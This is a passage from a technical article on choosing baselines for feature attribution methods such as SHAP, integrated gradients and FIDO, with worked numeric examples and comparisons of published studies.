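| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of x₁ | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Attribution of x₂ | 0 | 0.68 | 1 |

The sampling column holds for both marginal and conditional sampling, which happen to agree at this input. The conditional-mean attributions average each feature's contribution over the two orders. If x₁ comes first, it adds 0.64 and x₂ adds 0.36. If x₂ comes first, it adds 1 and x₁ adds nothing. The averages, 0.32 for x₁ and 0.68 for x₂, sum to 1. Adding them to the average prediction of 1 gives 2, but the model's output is 1.

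Two errors produce these numbers. The first is in the empty coalition, the row in which no features are known. Shapley values sum to the value with all features known minus the value with none known, so only these two rows can affect the total. With all features known, there is nothing to fill in, so the whole error in the total comes from the empty coalition, where the shortcut gives 0 instead of 1.

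The other error is in the row where only x₁ is known, and it affects how the total is divided. Repairing one row at a time separates the two:

| Rows repaired | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Only "none known" | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Only "x₁ known" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the starting value with the true average prediction would make the sum correct but leave both attributions wrong. The attribution of x₁ would also change sign.

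The error in each row is approximately half the trace of the product of the Hessian for the missing features and their conditional covariance. When x₁ is known, this is half of 2 × 0.36, or 0.36. A stronger correlation reduces that error, to only 0.02 at a correlation of 0.99, but the empty coalition is still off by 1 because it has no known feature to narrow the distribution. The attributions become 0.49 and 0.51, which still sum to 1 instead of 0.

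Statisticians face the same problem when they make predictions from incomplete records. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021) applies the best possible predictor for complete data to records whose missing values have been filled with conditional means. The predictions stay close to the best achievable unless the predictor curves strongly in a direction in which the missing values are also very uncertain. This result is more reassuring for prediction than for Shapley values, because a record with one missing entry usually leaves little uncertainty, while a Shapley calculation also has to evaluate the model with most or all features missing.

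*On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019), from the same field, shows that replacing missing entries with the mean can be appropriate, even though it distorts statistics such as correlations. The result applies when the model is trained on data filled in the same way, so that it can learn to treat the mean as a code for "missing". A model trained on complete records treats the mean as an ordinary value, so the result does not support mean filling for that model.

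Averaging a few samples before running the model only partly avoids the problem. For a quadratic model, averaging k draws removes 1/k of the gap in expectation. With five draws, the value for x₁ = 1 would average 0.64 + 0.36/5, or about 0.71, while running the model on each draw and averaging the outputs would give 1 on average. The gap also matters for the MotionBench-XAI comparison described earlier, because the benchmark's "correct" attributions come from running the network on exact means. These attributions are correct for mean and conditional-mean baselines, but for a nonlinear network they can differ from what sampling would give.

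### When no real case resembles the average

The average of a dataset can be unlike any row in it. Suppose half the rows are at (2, 2) and half at (−2, −2), and the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂. The output is 4 for every row, so the average output is also 4. But the average input is (0, 0), where the output is 0. With this baseline, each feature of the input (2, 2) receives an attribution of 2, and together they account for a rise of 4 that never occurs in the data.

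Averaging attributions over baselines from the two groups gives 0 for each feature. A baseline at (2, 2) is identical to the input, so it gives attributions of 0. On the line from (−2, −2) to the input, the slope for each feature is negative in the first half and positive in the second, and the two halves cancel.

No training example constrains a network's output at (0, 0). A second network could give 4 on all the data and 3 at (0, 0), and its mean-baseline attributions would sum to 1 instead of 4. For averaged attributions, the line from (−2, −2) to (2, 2) also crosses the empty region. The network's behavior there can affect how credit is divided but not the sum, which depends only on outputs for real rows.

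Conditional means work better here once one feature is known. If x₁ is 2, the row must belong to the upper group, so the conditional mean of x₂ is exactly 2. But the empty coalition is still evaluated at (0, 0), and that alone gives each feature an attribution of 2 instead of 0.

Averaging categorical variables causes a similar problem. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that the mean of a variable for sex can be half female and half male, a value that no row contains.

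They also give a good argument for the mean over zero. In one of their linear models, being male lowers the output by 10. With a baseline of zeros, a man's sex gets an attribution of 0 if male is coded as 0, and −10 if male is coded as 1. A mean baseline gives −5 under either coding, because the mean changes with the coding. Zero often has no natural meaning in tabular data. The mean avoids this problem but isn't necessarily neutral. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tables rarely have a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can change an explanation substantially.

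### Where the shortcut came from

The independence assumption that Lundberg and Lee used to approximate SHAP's conditional value function was the first of two simplifications. In the notation used here, they are:

𝔼[f(xₛ, X₋ₛ) | Xₛ = xₛ]

≈ 𝔼[f(xₛ, X₋ₛ)], if the features are independent

≈ f(xₛ, 𝔼[X₋ₛ]), if the model is also linear

The second line is marginal sampling, and the third is Baseline Shapley with a mean baseline. Assuming linearity but not independence would lead from the first line to conditional means instead. Lundberg and Lee present both assumptions as optional simplifications of the computation, so they don't claim that the third line is accurate for every model.

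Lundberg and Lee connect SHAP with older methods through its final approximation, which replaces missing features with their average values. They treat LIME's replacement of a hidden image patch with an average of neighboring pixels as equivalent to this approximation. They also interpret DeepLIFT's reference as the average input. Under that interpretation, DeepLIFT approximates SHAP values, assuming that the features are independent and the deep network is linear. The linearity assumption is awkward because people use deep networks for their nonlinearity.

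For a linear model with independent features, "A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" gives the correct attributions but states the starting value as the constant b. The starting value and the attributions add up to the model's output only if the starting value is b + Σ wᵢ𝔼[Xᵢ], the output at the average input. This equals b only when Σ wᵢ𝔼[Xᵢ] = 0.

DeepSHAP originally used the average input as its single reference, which follows this reading. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) already replaced this with averaging over separate baselines, as described earlier.

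Common software still offers this shortcut. SHAP's documentation suggests using the whole training set as background data for small problems, and a single reference value or a k-means summary for larger ones. K-means divides the data into k clusters and represents each by its average. Setting k to 1 gives the mean baseline, and setting it to the number of rows gives the full dataset.

Between these extremes, summarizing removes the part of the gap that comes from differences between clusters and keeps the part that comes from variation within them. The table shows this for the two-feature model at (3, 1), with the best possible clusters for x₁. The attribution of x₂ is 1 in every row because the model is linear in x₂.

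| Number of clusters | Starting value | Attribution of x₁ | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 2.36 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 2.19 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 1.92 | 2.08 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 2.02 | 0.02 |

Ten clusters are nearly enough for one curved feature, but they can be far too few for dozens of features, because much more variation remains inside each cluster. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) therefore treats a k-means summary as defining a different set of Shapley values, rather than as giving a noisy estimate of those for the training data. Repeating the calculation would not reveal the difference, because the same summary produces the same bias every time.

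The k-means function in interpret-community's `interpret_community.common.gpu_kmeans` module, which is based on SHAP's, can round each feature of a cluster average to the nearest value in the data. This turns "half male" into a valid category, but it rounds each feature separately, so the resulting combination of values may still never occur. Rounding also moves the summary away from the true average, so it can introduce a small error even for a linear model.

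### When the mean is good enough

For a linear model, a mean baseline gives the same attributions as averaging over the background data, so SHAP's LinearExplainer uses only the data's mean and covariance. For correlated features, SHAP also has a tool to fill in missing values from the observed ones, using a linear method by default. A single filled-in value is enough for a linear model, but for a nonlinear model it creates a conditional-mean baseline.

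A nonlinear model can also be close to linear over the range in which the data vary. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), a paper on explanation software, explains a random forest that predicts California house prices, using random rows, k-means centers or all 16,512 training rows as background data. The three explanations were very similar. This is one dataset, and k-means centers simplify the data less than a single mean does, but it shows that the error from summarizing the background data need not be visible in practice.

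Sometimes the user wants to compare with the average itself. In the earlier climate example, the intended starting point was the network's output for the average map of 1850 to 1880. The same applies to any averaged reference, such as an average scan of healthy patients or the average activation that researchers substitute for part of a language model in mean ablation. In each case, the attributions explain a difference from the output at that average, which may not equal the average output.

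A comparison of two numbers shows whether the distinction matters for a given model:

1. Average the background rows and run the model on the result, to get f(mean).
2. Run the model on every row and average the outputs, to get the mean of f.
3. Compare the difference with the standard deviation of the outputs, which measures how much predictions typically vary.

For the two-feature model, the difference is 1 and the standard deviation is 2.65, so the difference is 38 percent of a typical deviation, which is too large to ignore. SHAP stores the starting value as expected_value, but despite the name, this is f(mean) when the background is a single mean. The attributions always sum to the output minus expected_value, so the useful check is to compare expected_value with the average prediction on the full data.

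*EMS Coreset* (2026), which tests ways to compress background data for gradient-boosted trees, measures this error in the starting value and the errors in the attributions. Both measurements are needed because a correct starting value does not guarantee correct attributions. Hentschel (2026) explains in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* that the value with no known features depends only on the average prediction over the background, but the values for other subsets of known features depend on the background's whole distribution.

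When features have opposite curvatures, their errors can cancel in the total but remain in the individual attributions. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² − x₂² with independent standard normal features, f(mean) and the mean of f are both 0. At the input (1, 1), a mean baseline gives attributions of 1 and −1. Averaging attributions over baselines drawn from the data gives 0 and 0, because each feature's squared value of 1 equals its mean square.

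A more reliable test is to compute attributions for a few inputs twice, once with the mean baseline and once averaged over a random sample of baselines. Even a small sample can be the better choice. In the two-feature model, the mean baseline's attribution for x₁ is always off by 1, while the typical error from averaging over random baselines falls to 1 with six baselines and keeps shrinking as more are added.

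## Choosing the reference set to fit the question

A mean baseline and an average over random rows both compare a case with the data as a whole, but the person who wants the explanation often has a narrower comparison in mind. A rejected loan applicant, for example, may want to know how the application differed from successful ones. In this view, each baseline corresponds to a question, so choosing a baseline starts with deciding which question to answer.

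### Baselines as questions

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites psychological evidence that people usually ask why one event happened instead of another. In an attribution method, the baseline supplies the other event. Merrick and Taly (2019) apply this idea to Shapley values in *The Explanation Game*, interpreting attributions as the contrast between an input and a chosen set of reference inputs. The references should therefore match the question.

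Merrick and Taly use the example of a moving company whose model recommends hiring only men who are good at lifting. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40 percent are men who don't, and 10 percent are women who don't. The table lists explanations for why a man who lifts well got a score of 1. The first row comes from Merrick and Taly, and the others follow from the same numbers.

| Reference group | Credit for being male | Credit for lifting | Sum |
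|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Rejected applicants | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Rejected men | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejected women | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Lifting gets nine times as much credit as being male in the first two rows because most of the rejected applicants are also men. This is a reasonable answer to what sets this man apart from the other applicants, though Merrick and Taly find the imbalance unintuitive because the model treats the two features symmetrically. An auditor looking for sex discrimination needs the last row. Comparing the man only with other men gives sex no credit, even though the model never recommends a woman.

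*Do not explain without context* (2021) shows the same effect in a credit-scoring model. It explains the score of one applicant, who later defaulted, relative to three reference groups: all applicants, those who repaid their loans, and those who defaulted. The importance of the variables changed with the group.

A single reference group for everyone can also be too broad. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) notes that the training data may contain people very unlike the customer asking, and that customers can relate more easily to a set of similar customers. Its method compares each person with counterfactual cases chosen for them.

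### Canonical Integrated Gradients

One question needs no particular comparison group: why did the model give this output rather than the one it would give with no information about the case? Hentschel calls the second output the neutral prediction. For regression, it is the average outcome, and for classification, it is the overall share of each class. Canonical Integrated Gradients, the method that Hentschel builds on this idea, uses real data points whose predictions are close to neutral as baselines. It has four steps:

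1. Define the neutral prediction f₀. For the earlier model f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, f₀ is the average output, 2.
2. For each data point k, compute the gap rₖ = f(xₖ) − f₀ and the weight exp(−½(rₖ/τ)²), then rescale the weights to sum to 1. The weights qₖ are largest for predictions near f₀. The bandwidth τ determines how fast they fall off, and Hentschel suggests setting it to a low percentile of the absolute gaps, such as the fifth.
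3. Correct the weights so that the average prediction is exactly neutral. If the weighted gaps have mean μ and variance σ², the new weights are wₖ = qₖ[1 − μ(rₖ − μ)/σ²]. Their average gap is μ − μσ²/σ² = 0.
4. Compute integrated gradients from each data point and average the attributions with the weights wₖ.

The table shows the calculation with four data points and τ = 1. The input being explained is (3, 1), whose output is 5.

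| Data point | Prediction | Gap | Weight | Corrected weight | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0.426 | 0.434 | 3 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 3 | 1 | 0.258 | 0.222 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0.258 | 0.304 | 3 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0 | 1 |

Before the correction, the weighted average prediction is 2.115. The correction moves weight from points with high predictions to the point with a low one, which brings the average to 2. The weighted attributions are then 2.21 for x₁ and 0.79 for x₂, which sum to 5 − 2 = 3. In other datasets the formula can produce negative weights. Setting those to zero would move the average away from neutral, so Hentschel instead solves for the closest nonnegative weights that give a neutral average.

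With a million data points instead of four, the near-neutral reference set gives attributions of about 2.44 and 0.56 at (3, 1), while expected gradients gives 2 and 1. Both pairs sum to 3, but they divide it differently because inputs with a neutral prediction are not typical inputs. If x₁ is near its average of 0, then (x₁ − 1)² is near 1, and the output reaches 2 only if x₂ is also near 1. Among the near-neutral points, x₂ therefore averages about 0.44 instead of 0, and (x₁ − 1)² averages about 1.56 instead of 2. The mean baseline gives 3 and 1, which sum to 4 instead of 3 because of the Jensen gap.

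Attributions also vary less across near-neutral baselines than across baselines drawn from all the data. In this model, their variance, summed over the two features, is 1.83 for near-neutral baselines and 7 for baselines drawn from all the data. Expected gradients therefore needs nearly four times as many random baselines for the same precision when it draws them from all the data.

### How much the neutral reference changes explanations

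Hentschel tested the method on a network that recognizes handwritten digits in 8 × 8 pixel images. The network classified 98.1 percent of the 540 test images correctly. Hentschel computed attributions for the network's logits, the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities.

Canonical Integrated Gradients and expected gradients gave each pixel almost the same importance when averaged over the test images, with a correlation of 0.989. The correlation between Canonical Integrated Gradients and a mean-image baseline was 0.990, but with a black baseline it was only about 0.75. Explanations of individual images differed much more. Canonical Integrated Gradients ranked the same pixel first as expected gradients in only about 55 percent of images, and as the mean-image baseline in 59 percent. Its top five pixels typically had four in common with the top five from expected gradients or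 the mean-image baseline, and two or three in common with those from the black baseline.

These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, because nobody knows the correct attributions for this network. The individual reference images were also probably not neutral. The network's log loss of 0.062 on the test images means it typically gave the correct digit a probability of about 94 percent, whereas a neutral prediction gives each digit about 10 percent. Few training images can have come close to neutral. The weighted average was exactly neutral, but the images behind it were probably ones that the network confidently assigned to different digits. This would also explain why neutral baselines reduced the variance so little here, with expected gradients needing only about 1.08 times as many baselines.

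In a second experiment, a network predicted the logarithm of house prices in Ames, Iowa, from about 80 features. The neutral prediction, the average log price in the training data, corresponds to about $165,000. For a house with average features, the network predicted about $154,500, so a mean baseline starts about 6 percent too low. Still, the average importance of the features correlated at 0.996 with that from expected gradients and at 0.995 with that from the mean baseline. The most important feature differed for 17 to 20 percent of individual houses.

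Canonical Integrated Gradients took 1.5 seconds to explain predictions for 1,000 houses, compared with 18.7 seconds for expected gradients. It was faster mostly because it used 123 baselines instead of 1,000. Expected gradients with 123 random baselines would take roughly 2.3 seconds but lose some precision.

### A reference with a uniform prediction

A baseline can also represent "no information" by producing an output that favors no class. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) proposed choosing baselines this way. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability and is highest when all classes are equally likely.

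The two definitions of neutral agree if the classes are equally common but can differ greatly otherwise. Suppose 1 percent of patients have a disease and a model predicts a 10 percent risk for one patient. That patient's features raise the log-odds by 2.40 relative to the 1 percent base rate, but lower the log-odds by 2.20 relative to a uniform prediction of 50 percent.

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses the uniform prediction as a target instead of looking for an image that already produces it. The method changes the photograph in small steps that move the network's prediction toward uniform, then adds up the gradients along the way. The image where the process stops serves as the baseline, so the user doesn't have to choose one. The method also allows other targets, such as a tie between two classes for someone who wants to know why the network preferred one to the other.

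One study compared FRInGe with ten other methods on 1,001 ImageNet photographs and six networks. One of its measures, MAS-insertion, restores the pixels of a blurred photograph in order of importance and checks whether their cumulative attribution rises in step with the network's confidence. FRInGe had the best average on five of the six networks. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, compared with 0.443 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.577 for BlurIG, which integrates over increasingly blurred versions of the image. On the plain insertion test, which depends only on the order of the pixels, BlurIG scored 0.563 and FRInGe 0.492. That test also blurs images, which may favor BlurIG.

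The process doesn't always reach the target. On ResNet-50, even with no limit on how far the image could move at each step, the final predictions were on average about as spread out as an even split over 88 of the 1,000 classes. The attributions explain the difference from the image the process reached, even if its prediction misses the target.

A uniform prediction also doesn't guarantee an uninformative image. In one example from a simpler version of FRInGe, the prediction became much more even while the image looked almost unchanged. Sundararajan and colleagues warned about this problem when they rejected near-zero scores as a sufficient test of a baseline. FRInGe counters it by favoring smooth images and smooth changes, so its baseline depends on a judgment about what images should look like as well as on the network's output. FRInGe is also slow. On ResNet-18, one explanation took 55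 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds for integrated gradients with 300 steps, and across the six networks it was about 5 to 22 times slower.

### Weighting baselines by a masking test

Some methods choose baselines by how well the resulting explanations perform instead of starting from a question. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, begin with six artificial images: black, white, the photograph's median color, the average color of its corners, and two draws of random noise. For each photograph, they then do the following:

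1. Compute integrated gradients from each baseline and rank the pixels.
2. Mask the highest-ranked pixels until the network's score for the class falls to half, and count how many pixels this takes.
3. Weight each baseline by one divided by that count, rescale the weights to sum to 1, and average the attributions.

If masking 1,000 pixels is enough with the black baseline's ranking but 4,000 are needed with the white baseline's, the black baseline gets four times the weight.

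Tran and colleagues compared this method on seven networks with an equal-weight average over the same kind of baselines, which they call expected gradients. Weighting improved the score on a deletion test, where lower is better, by 19 to 36 percent. On ResNet101, for example, the score fell from 0.057 to 0.037. This is weak evidence that the explanations are more accurate, because the weights favor baselines that do well on nearly the same test. The other measure, the overlap between the most important pixels and a human outline of the object, improved by 6 to 19 percent. This evidence is more independent, though a network may legitimately use pixels outside the outline.

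The weights also change from one photograph to the next, so one photograph might be compared mostly with black and another mostly with noise. The attributions for each photograph still sum to the network's output minus the weighted average output of the baselines, but that average now differs between photographs. This makes the method better suited to finding the important pixels in one image than to comparing attributions across images. It also takes extra computation, because the masking test runs the network repeatedly for every baseline.

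### Mixing the input into the baselines

*Rethink Baseline of Integrated Gradients from the Perspective of Shapley Value* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces Shapley Integrated Gradients, which builds its baselines from the input itself. Each baseline keeps a random group of features at their input values and sets the rest to a default, such as zero. The method runs integrated gradients from many of these baselines and averages the results. The aim is to approximate the Shapley value without calculating each feature's contribution separately.

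The earlier function min(x₁, x₂), with default (0, 0) and input (1, 3), shows how close this comes. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, and the Shapley value gives each feature ½. With two features, the mixed baselines are (0, 0) half the time and (1, 0) or (0, 3) a quarter of the time each. From either (0, 0) or (0, 3), integrated gradients gives x₁ 1 and x₂ 0. From (1, 0), it gives x₂ 1 because x₁ doesn't change. The average attributions are 0.75 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂, halfway between the two methods' original attributions.

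Liu and colleagues tested the method on small maze games with 12 or 20 features, where they could calculate the Shapley values. Its rankings matched the Shapley rankings more closely than those from zero, mean or random baselines did. On 500 ImageNet photographs, however, removing the pixels it ranked highest affected accuracy about as much as removing those ranked highest using zero or mean baselines. Their claim of better image explanations is therefore based mainly on example pictures, in which the method highlights a bird's outline and less of its surroundings.

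The published algorithm also differs from the Shapley value in how it draws groups. The Shapley formula gives every group size the same total weight, but the algorithm draws very small and very large groups more often. With 12 features, about 89 percent of its baselines would be either the plain default or the input with a single feature missing. Because the default still represents missing information, the method does not determine which question the attributions answer.

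### Whether one neutral reference is canonical

Hentschel calls the neutral reference canonical because other baselines bring additional information into the comparison. But requiring a neutral output doesn't determine which neutral inputs to use. In the two-feature model, every point with (x₁ − 1)² + x₂ = 2 is neutral, and the explanation of the input (3, 1) can differ greatly depending on which of these points we use.

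| Reference | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 2) | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| All data (expected gradients) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Near-neutral data | 2.44 | 0.56 | 3 |

Hentschel's solution is to weight neutral inputs using the data, so that common ones count for more than rare ones. This is sensible, but it makes the explanation depend on who is in the dataset. Two hospitals could get different attributions from the same model for the same patient if one has older patients, even if the average risk were the same at both.

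The table also includes expected gradients, which starts from the same average output without requiring each baseline to be neutral. It arguably fits the original question better, because a patient about whom nothing is known could be anyone, including someone at very high or very low risk. Hentschel's reference set instead consists of patients known to have exactly average risk, and their features can be unusual as a result. At the average input (0, 0), for example, x₂ receives an attribution of −0.44, although its value is ordinary. This attribution is correct as a comparison with near-neutral cases but misleading for someone who wants to know which features are unusual.

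Sometimes no neutral cases exist. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that there may be no possible input whose output equals the model's average. In the hiring example, the average score is 0.5, but every applicant scores 0 or 1. All applicants are then equally far from neutral, so Hentschel's weighting would weight them equally, which is the same as using the ordinary reference distribution.

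Even the neutral value can be defined in more than one way. For classifiers, the paper on integrated gradients defines it by averaging the predicted probabilities, while Hentschel's companion paper on Shapley values averages the logits. In the earlier medical example, the average risk was 6.8 percent and the risk at the average log-odds was 1.8 percent, so a patient with a 4 percent risk would be below neutral by the first definition and above it by the second.

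Hentschel accepts that other questions are legitimate and calls them contextual. The natural reference for explaining a newborn girl's predicted adult height is other girls. The companion paper also allows a decision threshold as the neutral value and credits Izzo and colleagues (2021) with an earlier method that places the baseline on a classifier's decision boundary. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) takes a similar position on marginal, conditional and causal reference distributions: "each is the right answer to a different question."

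A neutral baseline can be the wrong choice for explaining a loan rejection. Suppose a bank approves loans when the model's score is at least 50 percent, the average score is 30 percent, and the rejected applicant scored 35 percent. Relative to that average, the attributions sum to +5 percentage points, so they would mostly explain why the applicant scored above average rather than why the bank rejected the application. If accepted applicants average 70 percent, the attributions relative to them sum to −35 points and identify where the application fell short.

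## Filling in removed image regions with generative models

A generative model trained for inpainting, the task of filling gaps in images, can replace a removed region with content that fits the visible pixels. This is conditional sampling applied to images. Copying values from another example can work for rows of a table, but a piece of one photograph rarely fits a hole in another. A patch from a random training photograph might replace a goose's head with a car wheel. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) combined inpainting with a search for the region that matters most to a classifier. They call the method FIDO because it fills in the "dropout region", the pixels that the search has dropped.

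### How FIDO finds a region

FIDO can look for the smallest region whose removal makes the classifier lose confidence in a class (the smallest deletion region). It can also look for the smallest region that preserves that confidence when the generator replaces everything else (the smallest supporting region).

A mask z has one entry per pixel, 1 to keep the pixel and 0 to remove it. The generator looks at the kept pixels and paints a filling x̂. The classifier then receives

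φ(x, z) = z ⊙ x + (1 − z) ⊙ x̂,

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Let s be the log-odds of the class. The two searches minimize

deletion: 𝔼[s(φ(x, z)) + λ × (number of removed pixels)]

support: 𝔼[−s(φ(x, z)) + λ × (number of kept pixels)]

The constant λ sets how much each extra pixel costs. (The formulas in the paper have the two size penalties the other way round, which would reward removing the whole image in the first search and keeping all of it in the second.)

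Trying every mask is impossible, because an image of 224 × 224 pixels has 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ of them. FIDO instead gives each pixel a probability θ of being kept and adjusts the probabilities:

1. Set every θ to 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of masks by flipping a weighted coin for each pixel.
3. Fill in the removed pixels of each masked image and run the classifier on the results.
4. Adjust the probabilities to lower the objective, and repeat for 300 batches.

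Step 4 needs a gradient, but the result of a coin flip is either 0 or 1 and has no useful slope. FIDO therefore computes gradients with the Concrete distribution, a smooth approximation of the coin. It draws a number u evenly between 0 and 1 and sets

z = sigmoid([log(θ/(1 − θ)) + log(u/(1 − u))] / 0.1),

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For u = 0.45, raising θ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises z from 0.12 to 0.89, so the gradient indicates which way to move θ. Dividing by 0.1 keeps most values close to 0 or 1. At θ = 0.5, about 89 percent of draws fall below 0.1 or above 0.9.

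To avoid speckled maps, FIDO optimizes a coarse grid of 56 × 56 probabilities, enlarges it to the size of the image, and penalizes abrupt changes between neighboring values. Computing one explanation takes about a minute on a graphics processor.

### A region instead of a division of the score

Suppose a photograph shows two geese and either one is enough for the classifier. The earlier two-input network had the same structure, and integrated gradients gave each input ½. Here the smallest deletion region has to cover both geese, while the smallest supporting region needs only one, and the objective doesn't determine which. Neither region satisfies completeness, because the probabilities θ don't add up to any difference in output. A pixel with θ = 0.9 is almost always kept by the search, but that doesn't mean it supplied 90 percent of the score.

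The filling also depends on what remains visible, so a pixel has no single baseline value. If only a head is removed, an inpainter may use the visible neck to fill in a head, but if the neck is removed too, it may fill the region with water. Expected gradients, by contrast, draws its baselines independently of the input.

### One filling or the average of many

In theory, FIDO averages the classifier's output over all plausible fillings, as conditional sampling does. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) points out that in practice FIDO, unlike SHAP, uses one filling per mask. FIDO's search still averages over many masks, each with its own filling.

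Averaging the fillings themselves would be a mistake. For example, a strip might have a black pixel (0) at the left end, a light pixel (0.8) at the right end, and four missing pixels between them, with one sharp edge that is equally likely to be in any of the five possible places. Every plausible filling has a jump of 0.8 somewhere, but the mean of the fillings is a smooth ramp of 0.16, 0.32, 0.48, 0.64. A model that outputs the largest jump between neighboring pixels gives 0.8 for every plausible filling and 0.16 for the mean. This difference is another example of the Jensen gap. In a photograph, the mean filling looks like a blur.

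Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, note that using a single generated filling biases the classifier toward whatever class the generator happens to depict. They suggest running the classifier on several fillings and averaging its outputs, which takes more compute as the number of fillings grows.

### Comparison with mean, blur and noise fillings

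Chang and colleagues ran the search for supporting regions with six kinds of filling, using a ResNet classifier and 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They drew the smallest box around all pixels with θ above 0.5 and scored it in two ways. The localization error is the share of photographs in which the box overlaps too little with a box drawn by a person. For the saliency metric, they cropped the photograph to the box, enlarged the crop, and ran the classifier on it. The metric is log(area) − log(p), where the area is the crop's share of the photograph, with a minimum of 5 percent, and p is the probability of the class. Lower is better on both measures, and small crops that the classifier still recognizes get low saliency scores.

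| Filling | Localization error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean color | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blurred copy | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Inpainting GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |
| No explanation, centered box | 46.9% | 0.414 |

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is trained to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Filling in regions with a GAN gave by far the best saliency metric and the worst localization error. Chang and colleagues attribute the localization error to the method marking small, informative areas, whereas people draw boxes around whole objects. That is plausible, but the last row of the table gives reason to doubt both measures. A centered box covering half of each photograph beat every filling except the GAN on the saliency metric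 and every filling except the local average on localization error.

Chang and colleagues used the mean output of the autoencoder's decoder because it worked better than random draws, so the autoencoder row doesn't test sampling either.

They also added the GAN to an older method by Fong and Vedaldi, whose masks can keep part of a pixel's value. The GAN has to know which pixels are missing, so they had to choose a cutoff for counting a pixel as missing. On 1,000 photographs, the localization error ranged from 57.5 to 90.2 percent depending on the cutoff, while FIDO's was 52.1 percent.

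### Deletion or support

Chang and colleagues preferred supporting regions to deletion regions. Lowering a class score is easy because any of 999 other classes can take its place, and the search for deletion regions tended to do this with scattered specks. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, came to the opposite conclusion using the same inpainter. When they kept only a bird and had the inpainter fill in a new background, it added feathers and beaks, because it had learned to fill holes in a scene rather than create a scene around an object. When they removed the bird instead, the inpainter usually produced a believable background.

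They measured how well different fillings remove an object by replacing the bird in 1,000 photographs. A classifier still identified the correct species in 26.4 percent of the pictures after blurring, 13.3 percent after graying out, 8.9 percent after inpainting and 4.4 percent after adding noise. Noise erased the bird most thoroughly, but inpainting does almost as well without making the picture look strange. Blurring is a particularly weak way to remove information, since the classifier's average confidence in the correct class was still 32 percent even when they blurred entire photographs.

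Unrealistic images distort explanations. LIME splits an image into patches (superpixels), hides random sets of them, and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. When Agarwal and Nguyen grayed out the hidden patches, the classifier assigned about 20 percent of the images to three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and a mushroom called hen-of-the-woods. When they inpainted the patches instead, its predictions were spread almost evenly across the classes.

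Adding the inpainter improved all three methods tested, though sometimes only slightly. LIME's localization error fell from 28.1 to 26.6 percent. The error for a simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's method fell from 24.4 to 24.0 percent, while FIDO's was 27.9 percent. Most of the simplified method's advantage over FIDO therefore came from its simplified search rather than from the inpainter. On a deletion test, where lower is better, inpainting improved LIME's score from 0.136 to 0.117. That test sets pixels to zero, so it did not favor methods that use an inpainter.

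### Stronger inpainters and diffusion models

In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) repeated the LIME experiment with LaMa, a more recent inpainter. They measured realism with the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares a network's internal activations on altered and real photographs. Lower values mean the two sets look more alike.

| Filling used in LIME | Distance from real photographs | Saliency metric | Agreement between repeated runs | Seconds per explanation |
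|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch's own mean color | 30.5 | −1.63 | 0.89 | 4.4 |
| Older inpainter (DeepFill) | 56.5 | −1.64 | 0.72 | 8.7 |
| LaMa | 6.7 | −1.77 | 0.85 | 12.1 |

By this measure, the older inpainter produced less realistic pictures than plain patches of color, which weakens the claim that early generative fillings kept images close to the data manifold. LaMa's saliency score is better, but the test used only 100 photographs, and scores varied far more between photographs than between methods. The fillings also made explanations less repeatable. Agarwal and Nguyen had found the reverse for the older inpainter, using gray patches and fewer random samples. Lindl and colleagues suspect repeatability suffers because the filling of each patch depends on which other patches are missing.

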